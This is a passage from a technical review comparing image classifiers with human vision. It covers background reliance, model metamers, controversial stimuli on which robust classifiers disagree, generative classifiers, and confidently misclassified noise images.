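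Changing the training data reduces background reliance much more reliably than changing the norm. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on ordinary ImageNet-9 pictures and another on pictures with random backgrounds. The ordinary network scored 73.8% with same-class backgrounds and 53.6% with random ones, while the other scored about 71% on both. But on unaltered photographs, where the background is a useful clue, the second network scored only 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training with ℓp budgets did not help in the same comparison. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also targets backgrounds directly, and argues that the problem arises because networks tend to let simple features dominate, whether or not they are relevant. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of object size and position, reports in its review of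 earlier work that spurious reliance depends more on a network's data than on how it is trained.

### How people use backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues did not test people, who also use backgrounds. A larger background gap makes a network less like people only if the standard network already relied on backgrounds at least as much as people do. If it relied on them less, the increase could bring the network closer to people.

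The best direct comparison between people and a network uses pictures of objects in fitting and unfitting scenes, such as a hatchet in a forest or in a supermarket. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* reports that the accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, was 27% lower in the unfitting scenes. People's accuracy was 13% and 14% lower in two earlier experiments on the same scenes. On this evidence, a standard network depends on the scene about twice as much as people do, and an increase in the network's dependence would widen the difference.

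VGG-16 may be a misleading stand-in for ResNet-50, though. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* found that the background strongly influenced shallow networks' answers but hardly affected those of deeper networks. Both people and networks did better when the background fit the object than when it didn't. People did best when the object was shown without a background, whereas the networks did as well or better with a fitting one. Even a fitting background seems to distract people a little, while networks use it as evidence.

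Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, tested backgrounds and objects separately. They blacked out the objects in ImageNet pictures, merged the classes into 127 and asked volunteers which object was missing. The volunteers took about two minutes per picture and were right 18.4% of the time, compared with 41.7% for an AlexNet trained on such pictures. With only the object visible, people were right 81.3% of the time and a network trained on objects 75.3%. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information that people don't extract. These results don't show how much a normally trained network uses backgrounds, because the AlexNet had learned from backgrounds alone.

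People and networks may also expect different things from the same scene. *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* compared people's estimates of how likely a scene was to contain a car or a person with the output of networks trained on scenes whose objects were hidden. The correlations were only 0.24 for cars and 0.21 for people. However, *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior* tested pairs of objects that belong to the same setting, photographed on a white background, and found that the networks' associations correlate with human perception.

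These comparisons make it likely that robust networks' extra reliance on backgrounds takes them further from people, but Moayeri and colleagues' study includes no human score, so the distance can't be measured. If people lost, say, 14% of their accuracy on ImageNet-9 when the backgrounds became random, they would depend on backgrounds more than the standard ResNet-50, which lost 9.7%, and less than the robust one, which lost 18.9%. The two networks would then be about equally far from people.

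The difference is easier to establish when the link between object and background is arbitrary. *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* paired objects with arbitrary backgrounds in a small training experiment, and the pairings strongly affected how the networks represented the objects. Moayeri and colleagues' red and green tints are also arbitrary cues.

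## Images a network treats as equivalent but people do not

Cue-conflict images and exchanged backgrounds test features that researchers already suspected, such as texture or scenery. Metamers can reveal differences that a network does not respond to, even if nobody has thought to test for them. To make one, researchers compute an image that produces the same response in a network as a photograph does. They then ask people what the image shows.

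### Metamers in human vision

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. As MIT News explains, the term originally described colours that look identical but consist of different wavelengths of light. A mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light if both excite each of the eye's three types of colour receptor by the same amount, because no later stage of the visual system can recover the difference. According to *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), vision researchers have since used metamers to study texture and crowding, the difficulty of recognising an object among close neighbours.

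Networks also discard some differences between images. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule from linear algebra that also applies to image classifiers. If an input has d values and only r independent combinations of them affect a layer, there are d − r independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the layer's response unchanged. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a layer with 1,000 outputs leaves at least 149,528 such directions. Every classifier of this kind therefore has metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same response, and it needs some of them to recognise a dog in any pose. A metamer of a dog picture is evidence of a non-human invariance only if people no longer see a dog in it.

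### How to make a model metamer

*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019) introduced the method for vision and hearing networks. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied it much more widely. For images, it works as follows:

1. Show the network a photograph and record the activations A of all units at a chosen stage.
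2. Start a new picture as faint grey noise, with values scattered around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Record the activations A′ for the new picture and compute the loss ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Change the picture slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, without changing the network. Repeat this for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size every 3,000.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels and the chosen stage has one unit, which adds them. The original is (0.2, 0.8), so A = 1.0. The noise picture (0.5, 0.3) gives A′ = 0.8 and a loss of 0.2. Raising both values by 0.1 gives (0.6, 0.4), which brings the loss to zero. The new picture is a perfect metamer, but its left pixel is the brighter one, as in the noise and unlike in the original. The procedure doesn't correct this difference because the unit doesn't respond to it.

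In a real network the match is only approximate, and Feather and colleagues required each metamer to pass two checks. First, its activations had to match the photograph's more closely than any match expected by chance, on all three similarity measures they used. They estimated the chance level from a million random pairs of training images. Second, the network had to assign the metamer and the photograph to the same class, out of 16.

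If two images produce matching responses at one stage of a network, they also match at all later stages, because each stage receives only the output of the one before. Earlier stages can still respond differently to the two images. Researchers can therefore find where in the network a non-human invariance arises by making metamers for each stage in turn.

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in the metamer rather than judge whether the metamer looked identical to the photograph. Naming is the easier test for the network to pass, because a person can notice that a dog has turned slightly and still call it a dog, and a classifier trained only to name objects doesn't need to preserve the dog's exact pose.

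### Recognition at successive stages

The image experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 classes such as bear, bottle and truck. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and clicked one of 16 icons. Each participant saw only one version of each picture. Most of the 12 experiments had about 20 participants, and 270 people passed the attention checks.

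Feather and colleagues first tested ten networks without adversarial training, five of which had trained on more data than ImageNet. People could recognise metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the photographs, but their accuracy fell from stage to stage to near chance, about 6% with 16 choices. The networks recognised their own metamers as accurately as the original photographs at every stage. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern.

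The result was much the same for hearing. Two networks had learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording. People choosing from 793 words recognised fewer and fewer metamers from later stages of the networks, and many of these metamers sounded like noise.

Several changes to the training made little difference. Four networks trained on unlabelled images still had late-stage metamers that people could hardly recognise. So did two networks trained on repainted photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues had used to increase shape bias. A network can therefore classify cue-conflict images more by shape than by texture and still treat a photograph and a patch of apparent noise as equivalent.

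### Adversarial training and its controls

Adversarial training helped much more. Feather and colleagues tested five robust networks from Engstrom and colleagues, who had reported that images with matching representations in a robust network tend to look alike. Twenty people named the metamers of ResNet-50s, and another 20 named those of AlexNets. They named the metamers of every robust version significantly more accurately than those of the standard one. The effect was large (partial η² above 0.85, out of a maximum of 1). Xu and colleagues describe the improvement as the largest among the strategies in the study.

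People still recognised metamers from the late stages of robust networks less well than photographs. The 16 choices also make the networks seem more human-like than they are, because someone who sees only a vague animal shape can rule out the bottle, the truck and most of the other icons.

One control replaced the attack with random changes of the same size during training. This brought no comparable improvement, so the attacker's search for harmful changes matters, and exposure to noisy pictures doesn't explain the effect.

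Another control tested whether the robust networks' metamers were easier to recognise only because they were smoother. An image that starts as noise keeps whatever noise the network ignores, as in the two-pixel example, and that noise may hide an object people could otherwise see. Feather and colleagues penalised differences between neighbouring pixels when they made metamers for a standard AlexNet. The penalty made these metamers easier for people to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than a robust AlexNet's metamers made without it.

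Networks often shrink their internal maps by keeping only some of the values, which can turn a fine pattern into a false coarse one. This effect, called aliasing, also makes a finely striped shirt shimmer on television. LowpassAlexNet, a version of AlexNet modified to reduce aliasing, filters out the finest patterns before each reduction in size. This change made metamers from the middle stages much easier to recognise, but hardly improved those from the final stages. Aliasing therefore explains part of the problem in the middle of the network, but the problem near the end has another cause.

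The hearing experiments suggest that it also matters where the adversarial changes are made. Training with changes to the sound wave improved recognition for four of five networks. Training with changes to the cochleagram, a model of the inner ear's output that records the sound's strength at each frequency over time, improved it further. Limiting the size of changes to the cochleagram restricts quite different changes from limiting their size in the sound wave. Image classifiers usually train with limits defined on pixels, so a similar gain may be possible in vision.

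### Metamers compared with adversarial examples

An adversarial dog image is one that people would call a dog but a network would not. An unrecognisable metamer of a dog is the reverse, an image that only the network would call a dog. A perfectly robust network would recognise the dog in every slightly altered dog photograph, but it could also classify any amount of noise as a dog.

Adversarial training directly targets errors in which a small change to an image alters the network's answer but not a person's. Its loss does not penalise the network for classifying an image as a dog when people see only noise. Tramèr and colleagues found digits with this second kind of error inside a small norm ball. Metamers can be any distance from the original photograph, so searching for them can reveal a non-human invariance even where no small change makes the network misclassify the image.

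Feather and colleagues did not expect adversarial training to help, and they found that a network's degree of robustness predicts little about how recognisable its metamers are to people. Across all 26 image networks they compared, more robust ones did have more recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.73), but mostly because the robust networks as a group differed from the rest. Among 25 robust networks from RobustBench, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. A sample of 25 is too small to rule out a moderate relation, but ranking higher on RobustBench clearly doesn't guarantee more human-like invariances.

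Feather and colleagues compared LowpassAlexNet with VOneAlexNet, whose first stage uses fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise during training. The two were about equally robust, and both were more robust than a standard AlexNet, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's.

A good result on the metamer test is less informative than a bad one, because the test can show that a network ignores differences that matter to people but not that it uses the remaining information as people do. For example, a program that copied every pixel to its output would pass perfectly, since its only metamer would be the photograph itself, but it couldn't recognise anything.

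### Invariance to larger changes of content

Metamers generated from noise sample only some of the images a network treats alike. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) used a more targeted search in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*. They started with an image that strongly activates one output unit, such as the unit for "cup", and looked for another that changed the activations at an earlier stage as much as possible while keeping the "cup" unit's response nearly the same. An image generator proposed candidates and an evolutionary algorithm kept the best ones, so the method needs no gradients.

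They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. The kind of change depended on where they stretched the representation:

- Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast.
- Stretching a middle stage mainly changed texture.
- Stretching a late stage mainly changed the object's pose.

Twenty-five people then chose one of 12 classes for each image. When the search stretched the pixels, the robust network's images were easier to recognise than the standard network's, as in the metamer experiments. When the search stretched a deeper stage instead, the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier, which removed most of the robust network's advantage.

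We would expect this if training with a pixel budget mainly corrected invariances to changes that are large in pixels. The network could still treat objects as equivalent when they differ in ways no pixel budget describes. The robust version's gain in the metamer test would then overstate how closely its category "cup" has come to match the human one.

However, these images are less strictly equivalent than metamers. Tausani and colleagues matched a single output unit rather than a whole stage. When they first tested the robust network, by stretching the pixels, the unit's response still fell by 34% on average. The search could also reach only images that the generator, which was trained on natural images, could produce. Because of these limits, the comparison between depths is more informative than how recognisable any one set of images is.

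### Robust representations and peripheral vision

Harrington and Deza (2022) interpret the remaining gap more favourably in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*. People see detail only near the point they are looking at. In the periphery, the visual system seems to keep a summary of the texture in each region and lose the exact arrangement. An image that looks wrong when viewed directly may therefore be a perfect metamer in the periphery.

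Harrington and Deza used a standard and a robust ResNet-50, both trained on a nine-class version of ImageNet. Starting from noise, they made images that matched almost 900 photographs at the second-to-last layer. They compared these with texforms, images from a model of peripheral vision that keep a photograph's coarse layout but scramble its local texture.

Twelve people did two tasks while looking at the centre of the screen. In one, they saw three images in turn in the periphery, each for 100 milliseconds, and picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw an image at the centre and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it.

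People could almost always tell the standard network's images from the original photographs, however far from the centre of gaze they appeared. With the robust network's images, accuracy fell towards chance as that distance grew, much as it did with texforms. Harrington and Deza concluded that robust networks capture some aspects of human peripheral processing, and suggested that local texture summaries could also help explain why people resist adversarial changes.

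The resemblance to texforms comes partly from the experiment's design, because the researchers tuned the texforms to be about as distorted as the robust network's images. A decline with distance from the center of gaze is also weak evidence by itself, because any moderate distortion is harder to see where vision is less sharp. The standard network's images are too distorted to show whether this effect alone would produce the same curve.

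These results are compatible with those of Feather and colleagues, who asked people to name an image at the centre of the screen. Harrington and Deza asked whether people could distinguish two images at the edge of vision, and they accept that the robust network's images look quite different from the originals when viewed directly. A network whose late stages resembled peripheral vision would still be a poor model of how people recognise an object they are looking at.

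In *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer*, Berrios and Deza (2022) trained a vision transformer on attacks and rotated pictures. It could then separate texforms of primates from texforms of insects, which the standard version could not. Its average on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with recordings from monkey brains and with behaviour, rose from 0.442 to 0.488. Adversarial training alone raised it to 0.462. But across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between Brain-Score and the recognisability of metamers for any of four visual areas, so a better score on such benchmarks doesn't imply that a network's invariances are more human-like.

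### Invariances specific to one network

Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the other networks to see whether other networks can recognise a robust network's metamers when people can't. If they can, that would suggest the networks share a non-human invariance, perhaps because they train on similar images.

Late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 were generally as unrecognisable to other networks as to people. Other networks recognised metamers from robust networks more often. Across 219 stages of the image networks, the average accuracy of other networks on a set of metamers closely followed human accuracy on the same set. Part of this correlation is expected, because early-stage metamers look almost like photographs and are easy to recognise. But the difference between standard and robust networks also appears at the late stages.

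Feather and colleagues infer that many of the invariances are specific to one network, and that adversarial training removes some of these. This explains the improvement without requiring the network to learn any new concept. Once the network starts responding to differences that other networks and people already respond to, its metamers have to preserve more of the information they use.

Adversarial training does not remove all non-human features. Reznik and colleagues studied robust classifiers that disagree with each other and found that a large part of what remains is specific to individual models. They also found a broader gap between networks and people.

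People might also have invariances that differ from person to person, which would make the networks less unlike us. Nobody can check this by computing a metamer from a person's brain activity, as one can from a network's activations. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing made the networks' invariances much less idiosyncratic, so a recognition system doesn't need so many idiosyncratic invariances. That is a fair point about networks, but it doesn't show how many such invariances people have. *MAME* describes a search for metamers guided by people's own responses, which may eventually help answer the question.

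If these mismatches with human perception are specific to each network, matching several networks at once should reduce them. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted a noise image for ten steps to match one network, then for ten steps to match the next, and so on in rotation. They did this with groups of convolutional networks and groups of transformers, both standard and robust, matching at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

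Late-stage metamers from both groups of convolutional networks were recognisable, although the standard group had no adversarial training. The researchers report that other networks recognised late-stage images with an average accuracy of 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of their earlier experiments. Metamers from the robust transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognise them. A natural-looking image therefore does not show that a network has kept the information that identifies the object.

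Agreement among networks can thus remove some of the same peculiarities as adversarial training. However, part of the gain has a simpler explanation. Each additional network restricts more combinations of pixel values and leaves fewer ways the picture can differ from the photograph, so the picture would probably look more like the photograph even if the networks' invariances were no more human. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks and automatic measures of image quality, and did not test people.

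## Images on which two robust classifiers disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images using two networks at once, rather than the one used to make a metamer. A controversial stimulus is an image built so that two classifiers confidently give different answers, such as "3" and "7". At least one answer must be wrong, so the researchers don't have to assume in advance what people will see. Attacks within a perturbation budget require such an assumption, and it failed for 727 of the images that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked at 8/255.

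Ordinary test images are less useful for comparing classifiers, because accurate classifiers agree on almost all of them even if they use different features. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. This network could be more accurate than one that relies on the animal, and test photographs from the same source as the training images would not reveal that the two networks use different features.

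### Searching with two classifiers

Suppose the search should make classifier A detect class a in an image x and classifier B detect class b. Golan and colleagues score the image by the smallest of four numbers:

c(x) = min{ p_A(a | x), 1 − p_A(b | x), p_B(b | x), 1 − p_B(a | x) }

Here p_A(a | x) is the probability that class a is present according to classifier A. Each classifier estimates the probability of every class separately, so it can detect two digits in an image or none, as a person can. If A gives 0.95 to "3" and 0.02 to "7", while B gives 0.90 to "7" and 0.30 to "3", the four numbers are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70. The score is the smallest of these, 0.70, because B still gives 0.30 to "3". The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score, which has to reach at least 0.75. The search can't succeed if both classifiers assign the same images to the two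 classes.

The researchers compared nine classifiers on MNIST by showing 30 people 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of classifiers, along with 100 ordinary digits, and asking how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. People could not make sense of images made with two standard networks. Training one of these networks on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs as examples of "no digit" did not fix this. Images made with a network trained on ℓ2 attacks showed traces of digits, and people's judgments of them tended to match that network's. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks predicted people's ratings significantly less well than the ℓ2 network did.

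On CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues compared how well seven classifiers predicted 60 people's ratings of images. Two robust ResNet-50s, one for each norm, ranked above the standard networks. Only a hybrid network, which also learns how probable an image is, did better. Reznik and colleagues, whose team includes Golan, report that across both experiments people tended to agree with a robust classifier over a standard one, but that setting two robust classifiers against each other often produced images people couldn't recognise.

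The CIFAR-10 ratings are a poor measure of how often people saw no object, because the researchers told participants that each image contained hints of at least one class. They added this instruction after some pilot participants answered "nothing" for every image that wasn't a natural photograph.

An unrecognisable image is also an indirect test of a classifier's boundary between two classes. Ordinary training teaches a network to separate frogs from trucks, but not either from images that contain no object. Reznik and colleagues therefore looked for controversial images in which people would still recognise something.

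### Four robust ImageNet classifiers

The researchers used four robust networks with high accuracy under attack, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They searched over the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, instead of changing pixels directly. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a description of the class into a picture. The search adjusted those 128 numbers and two more, which set the mixture of the two target classes.

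If f and g are the two classifiers and A and B their target classes, the search minimises

L = −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

The loss is 0.21 when each classifier gives its target class a probability of 0.9, but 2.31 when one probability is 0.99 and the other is 0.1, so the search favours images on which both classifiers are confident. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm generates 22 images and shifts the search towards the inputs that produced images with lower loss, for up to 500 rounds. It needs only the classifiers' outputs, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that can make PGD fail.

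The target classes were four animals (a bird, a frog, a dog and a lion) and four vehicles (a ship, a garbage truck, a race car and a military plane). The four classifiers form six pairs, and each pair can be assigned two different target classes in 56 ways. The researchers ran the search eight times for each combination and kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 1,008. They needed extra runs for only 17 of these, so the search found disagreements easily.

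Sixty people then judged 168 images each, with no time limit, so that every image received ten judgments. They chose between the two target classes and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often people chose each classifier's preferred class on the images designed to target that classifier.

| Classifier | Unaltered ImageNet images | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Agreement with people |
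|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |

People don't always agree, so no classifier could match every answer. The human noise ceiling estimates the highest score a classifier could reach. To measure it, Reznik and colleagues compared each person's answer with the majority vote of the other nine people who saw the image. The two matched for 85.0% to 86.8% of answers, depending on which classifier the images targeted.

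### Why the average had to be 50%

The contrast between 50% and 86% is less informative than it looks. The two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers, and people could choose only between those two, so every human choice matches exactly one classifier and the two agreement rates sum to 100%. Each of the four classifiers was a target in the same number of images, so their average agreement rate has to be 50%, as it is in the table. Even four classifiers that agreed with people on 99.9% of the images BigGAN can produce would average 50% here, because the search keeps only images on which two classifiers disagree.

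A single classifier could still have scored far above 50%. To check this, Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four classifiers. They used the classifier's preferences as the probabilities of human answers and adjusted the randomness until the simulated people disagreed with each other about as much as the real ones did. The imitated classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, depending on which of the four it was. By the arithmetic above, the other three would have averaged about 38%, because they would have lost most of their conflicts with it.

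None of the four real classifiers stood out in this way. Even in the most uneven pair, human answers split 57.9% to 42.1%, which was not statistically significant. This rules out the possibility that only one of these networks categorises such images as people do. But the result doesn't measure how far any of them is from human judgment, because four networks that were all close to it would also score about 50% each.

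The same arithmetic limits two follow-up analyses, whose averages would be near 50% for any set of classifiers. Agreement ranged from 45.3% to 54.5% on images that all ten people classified alike, and from 48.0% to 52.6% on answers that people marked as certain. The analyses do rule out ambiguity as the whole explanation. When ten people agree that an image shows a lion and a robust classifier scores "garbage truck" higher, the classifier has clearly made an error.

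The researchers also computed a score that includes confidence. For each person, they ranked the answers by certainty and the classifier's preferences by strength, added a plus or minus sign for the chosen class, and compared the two lists on a scale from −1 to 1. Two classifiers with opposite answers can both score above zero if each has stronger preferences on the images where people agree with it. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero, while the two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero. The convolutional networks were therefore slightly more confident where they matched people, but the correspondence is weak.

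### Classifiers that the search did not target

The better evidence comes from testing each classifier on images that targeted only the other three. The average is not fixed in this test, because a classifier that was not used in the search can agree with either target. Agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%, well above chance but below the human noise ceiling. ResNet-101, the least accurate of the four under attack, agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L, the most accurate.

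Reznik and colleagues then tested another 17 robust networks from the top of the RobustBench ranking for ImageNet, leaving out close relatives of the networks used in the search. Agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%. The majority vote of the other nine people matched a person's answer 85.9% of the time, or 88.1% when the person's own vote was included. These two figures can differ only on images that split the ten people evenly, which works out to about 4% of the images.

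A person's answer is easier to predict from the majority's answer than from one other person's. Suppose eight of ten people call an image a lion and two call it a truck. For each person, the majority vote of the others is "lion", which matches 80% of the answers, but two people picked at random agree only 64% of the time. The researchers therefore also compared people in pairs. Two people gave the same answer on 81.3% of the images. An average robust network agreed with a person less often than a second person did, by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

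As with metamers, people may make their own peculiar errors that nobody can search for. Comparing people with the 17 networks avoids this problem because the search targeted neither group. The comparison is still not perfectly even, because the images had misled at least one robust network, and networks with similar training may share some of its mistakes.

Robust networks do seem to share some of their errors. Two of the 17 networks agreed with each other on 67.2% of the images, about as often as a network agreed with a person. By a rough calculation, a network that matches individual people 67.3% of the time must match the human majority on about 73% of the images. If networks made their errors independently, two of them would agree on 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, of the images. The actual figure is higher, so several networks share some errors, but many errors are not shared. Feather and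 colleagues reached a similar conclusion from metamers, many of which were specific to one network.

Agreement with people did not correlate significantly with accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under a PGD attack or the number of parameters (estimated rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With 17 networks, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 or stronger to be significant, so a moderate relation remains possible. Still, the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%, and there is no sign that the more robust ones agreed more with people.

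Even 67.3% may overstate the networks' agreement with people. A network counts as agreeing with a person if it ranks that person's choice above the other target class, even if it ranks one of ImageNet's other 998 classes above both.

### How far the result extends

All 21 networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. Networks trained on ℓ2 attacks might do better, since they predicted people's ratings better on MNIST and, in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, produced alterations that changed people's answers more. The images also all come from one generator, which mixed pairs from only eight classes. Another generator could reveal different disagreements.

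The main results include no standard classifier, so they can't show whether adversarial training helped. Standard networks might agree with people on, say, 55% of these images, which would make 67.3% an improvement, or they might agree just as often as the robust ones. The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 make an improvement plausible, because people tended to agree with robust networks rather than standard ones.

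Reznik and colleagues do not regard the errors as failures of robustness in the technical sense, because the search could exceed the perturbation budget. People consistently categorise many of the images it found, although the training objective does not directly constrain how the network classifies them.

### Generative classifiers

Reznik and colleagues suggest that a different objective could provide such guidance. The usual classifier is discriminative and learns only the probability of each class for a given image, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns how probable an image is within each class, p(x | y), and chooses the class that makes the image most probable.

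A generative classifier with a separate image model for each digit best predicted people's ratings on MNIST. Replacing the image models with ten separate standard networks did not reproduce its advantage. On CIFAR-10, however, the hybrid network's lead came from ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the two robust networks on the controversial images alone. A standard network pretrained on ImageNet best predicted people's ratings of ordinary photographs.

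Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested much larger models, which generate pictures from text. They used two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, as classifiers in the following way:

1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. Let the model reconstruct the image from the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", then do the same for every other class.
3. Repeat with different amounts of noise and choose the class whose reconstructions are closest to the original.

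A third model, Parti, computes the probability of an image directly. The table compares these models with other networks on the 17 sets of altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues assembled in 2021.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
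| ViT-22B, discriminative | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Imagen's errors were the most human-like, but they matched people's errors less closely than people's errors matched each other's (about 0.39). The other two generative models did no better than CLIP. Like robust networks, all three generative models were much worse than people at recognising rotated pictures.

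The last two rows suggest that much of the shape bias comes from noise rather than from generating images. Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise that Imagen and Stable Diffusion learn to remove, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. When they also added the noise during testing, the shape bias reached 78%. Noise hides fine texture, so the network has to use coarser patterns.

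Blur has the same effect. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% on blurred test pictures, with no further training. Blurring also made networks' errors more like people's. Imagen receives pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, which have already lost their fine detail, so its scores are weaker evidence for generative classifiers than they appear to be.

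These models also differ from ordinary classifiers in size, design and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed those differences by using the same kind of hybrid network that did best on CIFAR-10. The differences between the network's class scores determine the class, as usual, while their overall level determines how probable the image is. For example, scores of 5 and 1 for two classes give the first class a probability of 98%, and so do scores of 2 and −2. But the image with the higher scores counts as about 20 times as probable, a distinction that an ordinary classifier doesn't make.

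The researchers varied the weight α of the generative part from 0 to 1 and compared the networks with people on six tests, including shape bias, the spread of people's answers to ambiguous pictures, and the image regions that people find informative. The best match always came from a mixture, with α between 0.3 and 0.8. The purely generative network did worse partly because it learns nothing about labels at α = 1, and Chang Ortega and colleagues call its shape bias unreliable for this reason. Comparing the mixtures with α = 0 is more informative and favours adding a generative objective.

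None of the six tests used controversial images. According to Reznik and colleagues, researchers have yet to test whether generative classifiers draw more human-like boundaries between classes at the scale of ImageNet.

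## Unrecognisable images that robust classifiers accept with confidence

The unrecognisable images that Reznik and colleagues set out to avoid are also evidence of non-human features. If a classifier is 90% confident that a field of coloured noise is a dog, it is responding to something that people don't use to recognise dogs. Salvatore and colleagues tried to estimate how many such images there are and to determine whether the number falls as classifiers become more robust.

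In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues showed that a standard AlexNet classifies abstract patterns with near-certainty. In *SPOOF* (2025), Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated the experiment with newer networks and added a simpler search. The search starts from a black picture and repeatedly sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random level, keeping the change if the network's confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for a vision transformer, although more than 96% of each picture was still black.

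Gupta and colleagues then retrained the networks with unrecognisable pictures as an extra class. This protected ResNet-50 from one of the older searches, lowering the network's median confidence in that search's images from 79.5% to 2.6%. But their own search, with three times as many attempts, still reached 99.7%. None of these networks had adversarial training.

### Sampling the perceptual manifold

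Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class above a chosen confidence. For CIFAR-10, they collected examples as follows:

1. Give each of the 3,072 colour values a random level between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of the class, for example "dog", and move the image a small step along it.
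3. Return any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat until the network's confidence reaches 90%, then keep the image.

The procedure resembles PGD, but it raises the score of a chosen class instead of the loss and has no perturbation budget. The researchers collected up to a million images per class and measured how many dimensions the images occupy.

A set of images can vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Let the λs be the variances of the images along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix). The participation ratio is

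PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the images vary equally in all 3,072 directions, the ratio is 3,072. If instead two directions have a variance of 1 and the other 3,070 have a variance of 0.0001, the variances sum to 2.307 and their squares sum to almost exactly 2, so the ratio is 2.307²/2, or about 2.7. The images still vary in every direction, but the ratio mostly reflects the two directions with large variance.

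The second measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become almost equal as the number of dimensions grows. The number of images required for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat the measure's values for networks as lower bounds.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues warn in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) that the participation ratio is also highly sensitive to the number of samples. This is a minor concern for the CIFAR-10 networks, whose participation ratios levelled off as the number of images approached a million.

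### Dimension and robust accuracy

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the most robust networks it was about 250, and for natural photographs of one class about 10. The nearest-neighbour measure gave about 150 for the most robust networks and 24 for photographs. However, a caption in the same paper lists values of 289, 2,138 and 289 for three classes of one highly robust network. These are hard to reconcile with an average of 150, so the participation ratio is safer to rely on.

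Across 18 networks, most of them from RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower dimensions, and searches on them tended to end farther from the random starting image. The average squared distance rose from almost zero for the networks with the highest dimensions to about 600 for those with the lowest.

Salvatore and colleagues also looked at individual samples. The table shows the participation ratios they give for four networks, along with the classes whose samples they found recognisable.

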